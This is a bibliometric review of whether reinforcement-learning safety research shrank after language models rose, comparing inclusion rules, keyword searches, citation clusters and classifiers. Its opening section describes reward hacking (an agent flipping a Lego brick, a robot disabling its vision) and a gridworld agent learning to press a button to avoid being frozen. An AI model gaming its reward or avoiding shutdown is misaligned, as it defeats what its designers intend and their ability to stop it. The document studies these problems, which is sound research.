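# Bibliometric evidence on the rise and fall of reinforcement-learning safety publications

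## What reinforcement-learning safety is, and what is said to have declined

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Deep RL does this with neural networks, and in the 2010s it produced agents that played Atari games and Go better than any human. RL safety is research on keeping such agents from causing harm or pursuing unintended goals. It made up much of technical AI safety research between about 2016 and 2020. People in the field often say that it collapsed once large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, became dominant. Publication records can test this claim only indirectly, because nobody seems to have published a yearly count of safety papers on deep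 RL agents alone.

### An agent, a box and a goal

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment in which an agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid no larger than ten by ten. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal cell, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point for every step. A box blocks the way. The agent can push it down, which is quicker, or take a longer path and push it to the right, which leaves room to push it back later.

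Suppose, for illustration, that the quick route takes five steps and the careful one seven. The quick route earns 50 − 5 = 45 and the careful route 50 − 7 = 43. After enough trials the agent settles on the quick route, which leaves the box in a corner where no later push can free it. The designers wanted the box to stay movable, but the reward does not depend on the box. Leike and colleagues therefore also score the agent with a performance function that it never observes. This function takes the same reward and subtracts 10 if the box is in a corner or 5 if it is against a wall. The quick route then scores 35, while the careful one still scores 43.

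They call this a specification problem because the reward the agent learns from differs from the performance the designers care about. If the two match but the agent still fails, for instance because its surroundings have changed since training, they call it a robustness problem.

Another of their worlds concerns shutdown. The direct path to the goal runs through a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends, with the agent still losing the usual point per step. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so a frozen agent finishes at about −100. A button off the direct path disables the freezing, and an agent that detours to press it scores far better on average. The reward is therefore enough to produce this behaviour without anyone programming the agent to avoid being switched off.

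Agents can also score well on a reward without doing what the reward's designer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes a 2017 case in which Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead.

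Training can also be dangerous, because the system learns by trial and error. A robot arm that starts out moving at random can hit someone.

### The early agenda, 2016 to 2019

Three works did a good deal to turn these worries into a research programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied the list of problems. Writing from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, they set aside talk of superintelligence and asked how an imaginary office-cleaning robot might cause accidents:

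- It might knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (side effects).
- It might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes (reward hacking).
- It might throw out things people wanted to keep, because asking them every time costs too much (scalable oversight).
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without dangerous actions along the way).
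- It might carry office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

*Concrete Problems* says that some of its problems "only make sense in the context of RL", while others are just harder there. This distinction matters when counting papers. A study of image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar photographs builds on *Concrete Problems* as directly as a study of a reckless robot does, but only the robot study is RL safety.

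*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper from DeepMind, provided tests for eight problems, including the box and the off-switch. Leike and colleagues ran two deep RL agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden performance function wherever it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for handling the problem. They left out reward learning (inferring what to reward from human choices, demonstrations or feedback) because it was hard to express as a grid.

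OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which appeared on 21 November of that year, supplied a way to measure safe exploration in something closer to robotics. Simulated robots, one of them a four-legged machine named Doggo, cross a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and running into clutter adds to a cost that stays separate from the reward. The formal idea behind it is constrained RL. If *J*(π) is the reward that a way of behaving π can expect, *C*(π) its expected cost and *b* the limit on that cost, the agent has to

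maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *b*.

OpenAI explained the difference between ordinary and constrained RL with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. In constrained RL, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises during training until the car meets that rate. In the first trials, standard algorithms with an adjustable penalty unexpectedly did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a method built for such constraints, which overturned an earlier result.

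The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), noted that most training took place in simulation, where accidents hurt no one, and anticipated that this would change because the real world is difficult to simulate. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs working on safe exploration.

### When language models arrived

In mid-2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few written examples. In early 2022 it presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

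Claiming a decline since GPT-3 is different from claiming one since ChatGPT, which was released two and a half years later, and people close to the field disagree about which date mattered. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, starts a new period with ChatGPT. The professor who wrote *Diary of a Doomer* remembers safety research on current systems surging from 2020, because language models made the concerns obvious and commercially valuable. Papers take time to write and publish, so a conference programme from late 2020 is weak evidence of how anyone reacted to GPT-3.

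### Fewer papers, a smaller share, or less attention

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, writes in *We need a field of reward function design* that RL agents were big in the 2010s, but then LLMs came along and "everyone kinda forgot that RL agents existed". Jan Leike, first author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, made a milder claim in a post available on the Longterm Wiki. He wrote that a few years earlier, the path to artificial general intelligence had looked like training deep RL agents from scratch in games and multi-agent environments. He gave the change as one of his reasons for optimism.

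Byrnes was talking about RL agents in general and Leike about the likely route to a powerful system; neither was counting papers. "RL safety declined" could mean that researchers publish fewer papers on it each year, that those papers form a smaller share of safety research, or that people worried about advanced AI give the subject less attention. Any one of these could fairly easily happen without the others.

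The number of RL safety papers can rise while their share of all safety papers falls. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found that AI safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences grew from 6,946 papers to 20,160 over the same period, so those percentages come to roughly 35 safety papers in 2020 and 1,290 in 2025. If 20 of the 35 had concerned RL agents and that number had doubled to 40 by 2025, their share of safety papers would still have dropped from 57% to 3%.

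The 20 and the 40 are invented, but the growth in the total is Silva's finding. It is so large that almost any older safety topic would have lost share unless it also grew very fast. Both the size of that growth and a topic's share of the total depend on how safety is defined. Silva's definition covers work on highly capable systems and puts robustness research on narrower ones in another class, so a paper on a cautious warehouse robot is probably not among the 35. *Brainrot* (2026), a study of neglected AI risks, gives about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025 at a similar but smaller set of conferences.

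Attention can fall while the number of papers rises, because many of the people who publish on RL safety have never been much concerned with advanced AI. An engineer who wants a drone to learn without crashing has the same reasons to work on safe exploration after ChatGPT as before. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, describes a subject that is still in its early stages and attracting increasing attention within RL, with demand coming from autonomous driving and robotics. This description isn't based on yearly publication counts, and reviewers rarely say their own field is dying, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

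There is better, though indirect, evidence that reinforcement-learning safety lost attention among people who worry about advanced AI. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, many respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up relative of GPT-4 with some additions, while a smaller number thought it would take larger breakthroughs. Researchers who hold the first view have less reason to study agents that learn from scratch in environments such as mazes. But the interviews record what people expected, which is only a rough guide to what they then worked on.

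RL research as a whole kept growing, at least where machine-learning researchers publish. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics through 80,814 papers at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. RL grew smoothly throughout and remained the leading topic until 2024, while papers with a language-model keyword stayed below 340 a year through 2022 and then reached 3,720 in 2025. Byrnes's description of RL as forgotten is therefore wrong if taken literally. He may still be right about research on the kind of RL agents he has in mind, because a keyword count of "reinforcement learning" also includes papers that use RL to train language models.

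### The possibility that the work moved

An alternative to all three versions of the claim is that the work continued on different systems or under different names. The author lists lend this some support. The InstructGPT paper lists Leike, along with Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Alex Ray, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. Leike was at DeepMind, working on the safety and alignment of RL agents, when Lucas Perry introduced him on a Future of Life Institute podcast. A count restricted to agents in simulated worlds would omit his later work, making it look as if he had stopped publishing on safety.

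Researchers also now apply concepts from reinforcement-learning safety to language models. In *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) sort most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Their standard example of goal misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that runs to the end of the level and ignores a coin that the experimenters have moved. They apply both ideas to language models and note that it can be hard to tell which one explains a chatbot's harmful answer. Labels have changed too. The bibliography that the writer Gwern Branwen files under safe reinforcement learning is now headed *‘AI safety’ tag*, and its entries for 2024 are mostly about language models.

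*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that today's AI agents face long-term objectives, receive feedback and take actions with delayed consequences, which is exactly how RL formulates a problem. On this view, their failures are instances of problems that RL researchers have formalised for decades. The paper calls for the two communities to collaborate, which suggests that they have not been doing so. If agent researchers are working on these problems without drawing on the RL literature, then research on the problems has held up better than RL safety as a field.

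Byrnes would not accept that the subject is the same. In a discussion under *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he separates RL that favours some of a pretrained model's habits over others from RL that produces all, or nearly all, of a system's behaviour. He thinks the second kind will return and that papers on RLHF cannot substitute for the missing work on it. The disagreement is partly about what belongs in the category, which counting papers cannot settle. It also affects some topics more than others. Reward learning was applied almost directly to training chatbots, but safe exploration had no such obvious use, because a chatbot of 2022 produced only text during training and could hardly injure anyone by trying something out.

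### The order of a fair test

A test of the decline claim must follow a particular order, because an error in an early step invalidates every later step.

1. Write the inclusion rule, the test that decides whether a paper counts as RL safety, before looking at any totals. Language-model training needs an explicit decision here, and the safest course is to report results with it and without it.
2. Choose the corpus, the set of papers to count from. If it leaves out control engineering and robotics, it can show a decline that is really a change of venue.
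3. Check the search by hand, in early years and late ones. Precision is the fraction of retrieved papers that belong, and recall the fraction of papers that belong that the search retrieved. If authors drop the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" while doing the same work, recall falls and the graph falls with it.
4. Count papers per year, and only then divide by a larger group, naming the group each time.
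5. Separate the subtopics, since growth in constrained RL could hide the end of work on side effects.
6. Treat citations as separate evidence. They record the use of old papers, which can rise long after people stop writing new ones of the same kind.
7. Compare the curves with GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT last, allowing for publication lag, the time between starting a piece of research and its appearance in a dataset.

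## Deciding which papers count and finding them

A paper might count as RL safety because of the concern that motivated it, the problem it addresses, or the words in its title and abstract. Researchers have built datasets using each of these criteria. Some ordinary papers count under one criterion but not another, and over ten years the choice of criterion can determine whether the field appears to have grown or shrunk.

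### Motive, problem and vocabulary

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel chose papers for their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database using an unusually explicit rule about motive. They define transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under their rule, which *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) reprints, concern about TAI must have directly motivated the paper, although the paper need not mention it. They exclude papers that someone would probably have written without that concern. Riedel and Deibel concede that judging motive is subjective, but they see no alternative because far too many papers are relevant to safety to include them all. They generally leave out work on self-driving cars.

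The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), selects papers by the problem they address. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Work on robustness, explainability, bias, reward specification and human control qualifies. If a paper doesn't state what a system is for, ETO makes a reasonable guess, for instance that nobody designing a self-driving car intends it to kill people. A paper on an RL driver that avoids collisions would therefore normally count under ETO's rule but not under Riedel and Deibel's. But ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, which probably rules out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

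ETO's list is much too broad for RL safety. A rule that selects papers by the problem they study would include those on safe exploration, constrained RL, reward learning, reward hacking, side effects and shutdown, whatever their authors' motives.

The vocabulary rule needs no interpretation, so anyone can repeat a search and get the same papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) began their review of the field, *AI Safety for Everyone*, by searching for words that start with "safe", "robust" or "align".

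Six real papers show how far apart the rules are:

- *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2019), by Krakovna and colleagues, tests ways of discouraging an agent from disrupting its surroundings, using gridworlds.
- *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, proposes a design for agents that would otherwise tamper with their own reward sensor.
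- *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, lets a person teach a robot arm about something missing from its reward.
- *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2020), by Yarats and colleagues, helps agents learn from pictures with less data.
- The Safety Gym paper applies constrained RL to simulated robots.
- The InstructGPT paper applies RLHF to a language model.

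| Paper | Motive | Problem | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes ("safe") |
| Everitt and Hutter, wireheading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety Gym, constrained RL | Arguable | Yes | Yes ("safe") |
| Bobu and colleagues, robot arm | No | Yes | No |
| Yarats and colleagues, learning from images | No | No | Yes ("robustness") |
| InstructGPT, RLHF | Arguable | Only if language-model training counts | Yes ("aligned") |

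Riedel and Deibel made the four firm judgments about motive, using examples that Alex and colleagues released. The other two papers could be judged either way. Both came from a company with researchers who worried about advanced AI, but a company selling a language model wants it to follow instructions regardless of such worries, and roboticists have their own reasons to want a benchmark for avoiding collisions.

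Two to four of the six papers therefore qualify under the motive rule, four or five under the problem rule, and four under the vocabulary rule. The vocabulary rule includes a paper that is hardly about safety and excludes two that work on central safety problems. Only the side-effects paper clearly qualifies under all three rules.

Motive is also hard to apply consistently as a criterion. Riedel and Deibel counted a 2018 paper by Plisnier and colleagues on letting a human adviser override an agent before it misbehaves. Its abstract mentions co-workers, users and clients, but not advanced AI. They left out the robot-arm paper, although it seems to have much the same practical concerns.

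The motive rule creates a worse problem for measuring trends, because it depends on whether a paper would have been written without any thought of transformative AI, and that changes with the market. Once companies wanted obedient chatbots, more alignment work would have been written anyway. A strict reader would exclude those papers and might then record a decline because the subject had become commercially useful.

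Byrnes's complaint that people forgot about RL agents concerns researchers who worry about advanced AI, so testing it requires judging the motive behind each paper. For the broader question of whether research on making RL agents safe shrank, it is better to select papers by the problem they study, because that still counts the research when the reasons for doing it change. Searching by vocabulary is best used to gather candidate papers for someone to read.

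### Searching by keyword

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did that reading, and their numbers show how much of it there is. They searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords of papers in Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work. To match, a paper needed all of the following:

- a term for AI or machine learning, with "reinforcement learning" among the options;
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
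- a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "model", "train", "deploy", "operate" or "delete".

The last condition excludes little, because few machine-learning abstracts lack all of the words "model", "data", "system" and "train". They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They added 117 more by snowballing, which meant following citations outward from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*.

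Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI, or whose results applied only to one narrow domain. This left 383 of the 2,783 papers, or about 14%. A graph of the raw hits would have mostly shown papers on other subjects, because machine-learning papers routinely call methods "robust" and use "align" for matching one image or sequence to another.

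Some of the discarded papers may well have been about RL safety. A method for keeping one type of drone or power grid within its limits is constrained RL, but it could have been excluded as too narrow. The 383 papers kept are a sample of general-purpose safety research in journals and conferences, so they probably underrepresent engineering work on the subject.

Safe RL was still prominent among them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occurred in the same title or abstract and found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe RL, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail). The safe-RL cluster centred on controlling agents under constraints in uncertain, changing environments. Most of the studies tested their methods in simulation, though a considerable number dealt with controlling non-linear systems. Because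 the clusters group words rather than papers, they show that safe RL had a distinct vocabulary but not how many papers used it.

A separate classification by type of risk comes a little closer to a count. Of eight types, noise and outliers ranked first, unsafe exploration fifth and undesirable behaviour last. Undesirable behaviour included agents that bypass their reward signal and agents that resist correction. On this evidence, the problems that most worried the safety community were already the least common in peer-reviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also observe that research on safer agents used to address mainly the technical difficulties of RL and has lately begun to address human values explicitly. If so, a search for "align" would find a larger share of the recent papers than of the older ones, even if both groups studied similar agents.

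The review reports growing numbers of safety publications since 2016, but its search closed less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Peer review and indexing further delay when papers appear in searches, so the review can't show whether RL safety declined in the ChatGPT era. It also excludes the LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum posts where safety researchers discuss much of their work, and any preprints that snowballing didn't find.

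Keyword searches will miss papers that use other words, as the wireheading paper shows. ETO's *New features*, an announcement about its research tools, calls the keyword approach "brittle" partly because researchers' wording tends to change over time.

### Following citations instead of words

Papers on the same subject tend to cite one another even when they use different terms. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used this tendency to find safety research. They looked for clusters where it was concentrated in CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications by their citation links.

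Toner and Acharya still needed key phrases to find relevant clusters. Their list included "safe exploration", "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback", "wireheading" and "specification gaming". In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a phrase from the list and at least half the papers concerned AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of these, and discarded any cluster where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

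The method's strength is its low threshold of 5%. Once a cluster qualifies, all its papers are counted, including those that never use a listed phrase and that a keyword search would have missed.

Three of the eight clusters concerned reward learning. Toner and Acharya give the share of relevant papers in each cluster twice, once in the main text and once in an appendix, and the figures differ:

| Subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant (main text) | Relevant (appendix) |
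|---|---|---|---|
| Robots learning from and working with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
| Inferring rewards from behaviour, human feedback or demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

The clusters held 4,039 papers in total. The percentages in the main text imply that about 2,900 were relevant, while those in the appendix imply about 2,550. Each percentage has a margin of error of ten points either way, but that can't explain the 25-point gap between the main text and the appendix for the middle cluster. One of those two figures is presumably a mistake.

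Output in the reward-learning clusters grew substantially in the second half of the 2010s. China's output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019, while the European Union's changed relatively little in the later years. Overall, output grew less rapidly than in robustness or interpretability because reward learning started from a higher base. The three most-cited works in its clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, well before *Concrete Problems*. Reward learning was an established subject in robotics before AI safety researchers took it up, so not all of its later growth is due to them.

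Toner and Acharya had the same doubt. They call reward learning a more awkward fit for "AI safety" than their other two areas, because much of the work seemed to aim at things like making robots more responsive to individual users. They also hesitated over learning from demonstrations, in which a robot copies what it sees a person do, because much of that research did not seem to be moving towards richer reward functions. They decided to include it. A strict motive rule might well exclude most of these papers, and even a problem rule could exclude a good part of the largest cluster.

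The study covers the rest of RL safety less well. "Safe exploration" was one of the search phrases for robustness, but the three robustness clusters were about adversarial examples, data poisoning and the testing of machine-learning systems. No cluster on safe exploration or constrained RL appeared, although safe RL formed one of the four groups of terms in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map. The most likely explanation is that safe-RL papers mostly cite work on RL and control engineering, so they sit in large clusters on those subjects, where fewer than one paper in 20 uses one of the search phrases. The list of phrases also lacked "safe reinforcement learning" and "constrained". Toner and Acharya warn that reward-learning papers using deep RL might have ended up in a general deep-RL cluster that they would not have counted.

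*Concrete Problems* was also misplaced, in a cluster of 1,268 works on the future of AI that included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Less than half of this cluster was AI research, so the cluster failed the entry test, and Toner and Acharya describe it only in an appendix. A count based only on citations would have put one of the founding papers of RL safety outside technical safety research.

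Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's total of 2,666 papers on all aspects of AI safety also seems too low for a query as broad as the one they published. The largest robustness cluster alone held 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, and researchers in that area use the word "robust" constantly. Perhaps they applied a further filter, which anyone extending their count to 2025 would need to know.

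Citation clusters can distort measurements of change because the map has to be redrawn from time to time as new papers add citation links. An update in August 2021, after the analysis but before its publication, dissolved all eight clusters and left only approximate successors. If papers on human feedback began citing mainly language-model research after 2022, a redrawn map could move them into a language-model cluster. Reward learning would then seem to shrink even if people were writing more about it. Toner and Acharya describe growth only to about 2020, which provides a baseline for later years but no evidence of what happened in them.

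### Classifiers that read titles and abstracts

Reading every candidate paper is the most reliable approach, but it soon becomes impossible. A classifier is a program that learns from papers people have already sorted and then sorts the rest. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, explains how ETO built a classifier for AI safety.

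ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They also wrote 83 simple rules for roughly guessing an article's label, mostly from keywords, venues or dates, and used them to produce approximate labels for a larger set that included 15,000 unread articles. A statistical model trained on the approximate labels makes the final classification. Measured against the staff's labels, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

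According to ETO's *ai safety* page, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. These totals use ETO's broad definition of safety, so they could easily hide a fall in RL safety publications.

ETO's corpus also has scores for articles' relevance to research subfields, including reinforcement learning (RL). Counting the articles that are both safety research and RL could still give something close to the yearly series that nobody seems to have published. ETO doesn't release the corpus, but its *Documentation* for a companion dataset explains that the same safety labels are available for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Someone could combine those labels with a search for RL terms, but would then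 have to separate out papers on RLHF for language models by hand or with another classifier.

Several features of ETO's approach would affect such a series:

- Some of the 83 rules use the year of publication as a clue. If the model absorbed a tendency to call recent papers safety research, part of any rise over time would come from the model.
- Many of the rules look for keywords, so a change in vocabulary can lower recall here as well.
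- The most recent two years of data may be materially incomplete. A graph that runs up to the present could therefore turn down at the end for almost any subject.
- The classifier works from English titles and abstracts. It can't detect a safety experiment that an author describes only in the body of a paper.

A newer method is to classify papers with a general-purpose language model. ETO does this for research on language models and computer chips, though not for safety. It uses one prompt to have Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise a title and abstract in a sentence, and another to have it assign the summary to a category. To use the language model less, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), who were classifying AI papers in general, had it label a random 10% of the candidates and then trained a much smaller model on those labels. The recent studies of conference papers, including Silva's,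 also rely on language models.

A language model can identify the wireheading paper as safety research even if the paper contains none of the listed keywords. But the model learned what "safety" means from mostly recent text, so it might recognise a 2024 paper on chatbot alignment and mislabel a 2017 paper on risk-sensitive control as ordinary RL. Detecting this bias would require comparing the model's labels with those of human readers for papers from both years.

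### Correcting a count for mistakes

Once the precision and recall of a search are known, the correction is simple. Suppose the search retrieves *R* papers in some year. If its precision is *P*, then *R* × *P* of those papers really belong. If its recall is *Q*, those papers are a fraction *Q* of all the relevant ones. So

true count = retrieved × precision ÷ recall, or *N* = *R* × *P* ÷ *Q*.

For ETO's American total, this gives 11,829 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 10,800. The correction is small because the classifier wrongly includes only slightly more papers than it wrongly leaves out.

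In an invented example, a field produces exactly 100 relevant papers every year. The search's recall falls from 0.8 in the first year to 0.4 several years later, after authors have changed their vocabulary. Precision stays at 0.8 throughout.

| Invented figures | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers that exist | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Relevant papers found | 80 | 40 |
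| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Papers retrieved | 100 | 50 |
| Corrected count | 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 100 | 50 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 100 |

The uncorrected graph falls from 100 to 50, so a steady field appears to have halved. Using an average recall of 0.6 for both years gives corrected counts of 133 and 67, which still show the false halving, because a correction that stays constant from year to year doesn't change the shape of the graph. ETO's single pair of figures is therefore enough to adjust a total but not a trend.

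A keyword search can also make a steady field seem to grow. This would happen if "alignment" became fashionable and authors began using the word for work they had always done, which would raise recall. Falling precision has a similar effect, because the search returns more irrelevant papers.

### Checking one year at a time

Precision is easier to measure than recall. Someone reads a random sample of the papers the search retrieved from each year and records the fraction that satisfy the inclusion rule. A sample of about 100 papers is enough to estimate that fraction to within ten percentage points.

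Recall is harder to measure because the missing papers are not in the results. The checker needs relevant papers collected independently of the search, such as from a workshop programme, the reference list of a survey or a random sample of a conference's papers. The fraction of these that the search also found estimates its recall. A random sample is the least biased source but takes the most work. If 2% of a conference's papers concern RL safety, finding 50 of them means reading about 2,500 abstracts.

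Fifty papers is a small sample. In the invented example, a recall of 0.4 measured on 50 papers has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.54. The corrected count for the later year would lie between roughly 75 and 150, which is consistent with anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a half. With 400 papers, the range narrows to about 90 to 115. Few people will check that many papers for every year from 2016 to 2025, so a sensible compromise would be to pool the years into an early and a late period and check each thoroughly.

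Labeling papers by hand introduces error. When ETO had other CSET researchers relabel 256 of its articles, the two sets of labels agreed on only 75% of them. A trend study should therefore have the same people label papers from every period, in mixed order and with dates removed. Otherwise, a change in who labels the papers could be mistaken for a change in the field.

Readers can practise on real labels with RAFT, a set of 11 text-classification tasks that Alex and colleagues collected because people needed them done. One task is to decide whether a work is "TAI safety research" under Riedel and Deibel's motive rule. It has 50 labelled examples for training and 1,639 other items for testing.

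The task proved difficult. Alex and colleagues gave paid crowd workers the rule and the 50 examples, and took the most common answer of five workers on each of 100 items. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and averaged it over the two possible labels. The crowd workers scored 0.61, GPT-3 scored 0.66, and always giving the more common label scored 0.34. People without a background in AI safety evidently can't apply the motive rule well from written instructions. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) later reported a model that beat the crowd workers on average across all 11 tasks, by 75.8% to 73.5%. Current models should do better. However, the answers to this task are public, so a recent model may have seen them in training.

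Also, a high score would mean only that the model reproduces Riedel and Deibel's decisions. Riedel says they undoubtedly made mistakes in applying their criteria and missed "tons of papers". One of the 50 examples labelled as AI safety research is a 2005 paper by Tegmark and Bostrom on the chance that a microscopic black hole or a collapse of the vacuum destroys the Earth.

RAFT's mix of items is also unusual. Of its 50 examples, 28 count as safety research, and the rest include a 1973 economics article and a study of a stock-market crash. A conference programme has a far smaller share of safety papers and many more near misses. Precision depends on how common the relevant papers are. For example, a hypothetical classifier might accept 80% of relevant papers and wrongly accept 10% of the others. Among 100 papers, half of them relevant, it would accept 40 correctly and 5 wrongly, for a precision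 of 89%. Among 1,000 conference papers, 20 of them relevant, it would accept 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, for a precision of 14%. The same caution applies to ETO's 73.1%, because its published scores imply that about three in ten of its test articles were relevant. Toner and Acharya, using a narrower definition, estimated that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

RAFT needs another round of labelling for RL safety. Only about five of its 28 positive examples concern RL agents, and the labels don't distinguish them from work on decision theory, governance or forecasting. Riedel and Deibel also finished collecting papers in 2020. RAFT can therefore help test a classifier on the years when RL safety was supposedly at its height, but anyone comparing those years with 2024 will have to label the recent papers themselves and relabel some of the old ones to the same standard.

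## Counting papers in collections made by safety researchers, 2016 to 2022

The TAI database provides an early sign of a decline. Riedel and Deibel released it in December 2020 with yearly totals that showed fewer technical safety papers in 2020 than in 2019. They couldn't explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. Their totals cover all technical safety research, but RL agents were a large part of it at the time, so a real fall would be relevant to the claim that RL safety publications declined.

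### The drop from 2019 to 2020

Riedel and Deibel compiled the database as a side project, partly so that donors could compare safety organisations by their research. They aimed for near-complete coverage only in a core of about 360 works. Core works had to date from 2016 or later, have a traditional format (such as a journal article, conference paper, book, preprint or white paper), and have a link to at least one of 17 organisations concerned with TAI safety. These included DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They gathered another 570 or so items less thoroughly, including older works, blog posts and papers from other institutions.

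The researchers divided the papers into technical safety, which concerns how to design and understand AI systems, and meta safety, which covers subjects like forecasting and governance. Only the number of technical papers fell.

| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
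| Papers from elsewhere (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| Papers and web content together (likeliest reading) | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The last row can be read in two ways. Riedel and Deibel say that the numbers would be higher for 2020 if they included web content, and give 125 and 161 for "such papers". This most naturally means formal papers and blog posts combined, which would imply 33 web items in 2019 and 79 in 2020 if the figures cover all organisations. But the phrase could also refer to web items alone, in which case the combined totals would be 217 and 243, a rise of 12%. Technical output rises on both readings. Riedel and Deibel still put little weight on this, because a blog post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper and they chose which posts to include very haphazardly.

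The size of the drop also depends on whose papers are counted. The narrower count fell from 73 to 50, and the broader one fell from 92 to 82. If papers appeared independently at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about one time in 25, and a gap as large as the second almost half the time. Real counts vary more than this because papers share conference deadlines and research teams. The narrower count is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and the broader count is no evidence of one.

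### Testing the explanations

Riedel and Deibel weren't sure what caused the drop, but they suggested that some recent papers might not have been found yet. They found papers by asking the organisations and by searching existing reviews and bibliographies. An organisation has to hear about its researchers' papers before it can report them, and a review can't list a paper that appeared after it. A search in December 2020 would therefore have missed more papers from 2020 than from 2019, even if researchers had written the same number in both years.

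Riedel and Deibel counter that they found meta-safety papers in the same ways and saw no drop there. However, Riedel commented under the announcement that small safety organisations tended to answer emails more readily than large ones. The drop appeared at the largest contributors of technical papers, including DeepMind and OpenAI, so late discovery could have affected technical work more than meta-safety work. The database can't settle this because it records what Riedel and Deibel knew on one date. A second search for 2020 papers, with the same rule and methods, could settle it. Finding ten more papers than a matching search for 2019 would erase the drop in the broader count.

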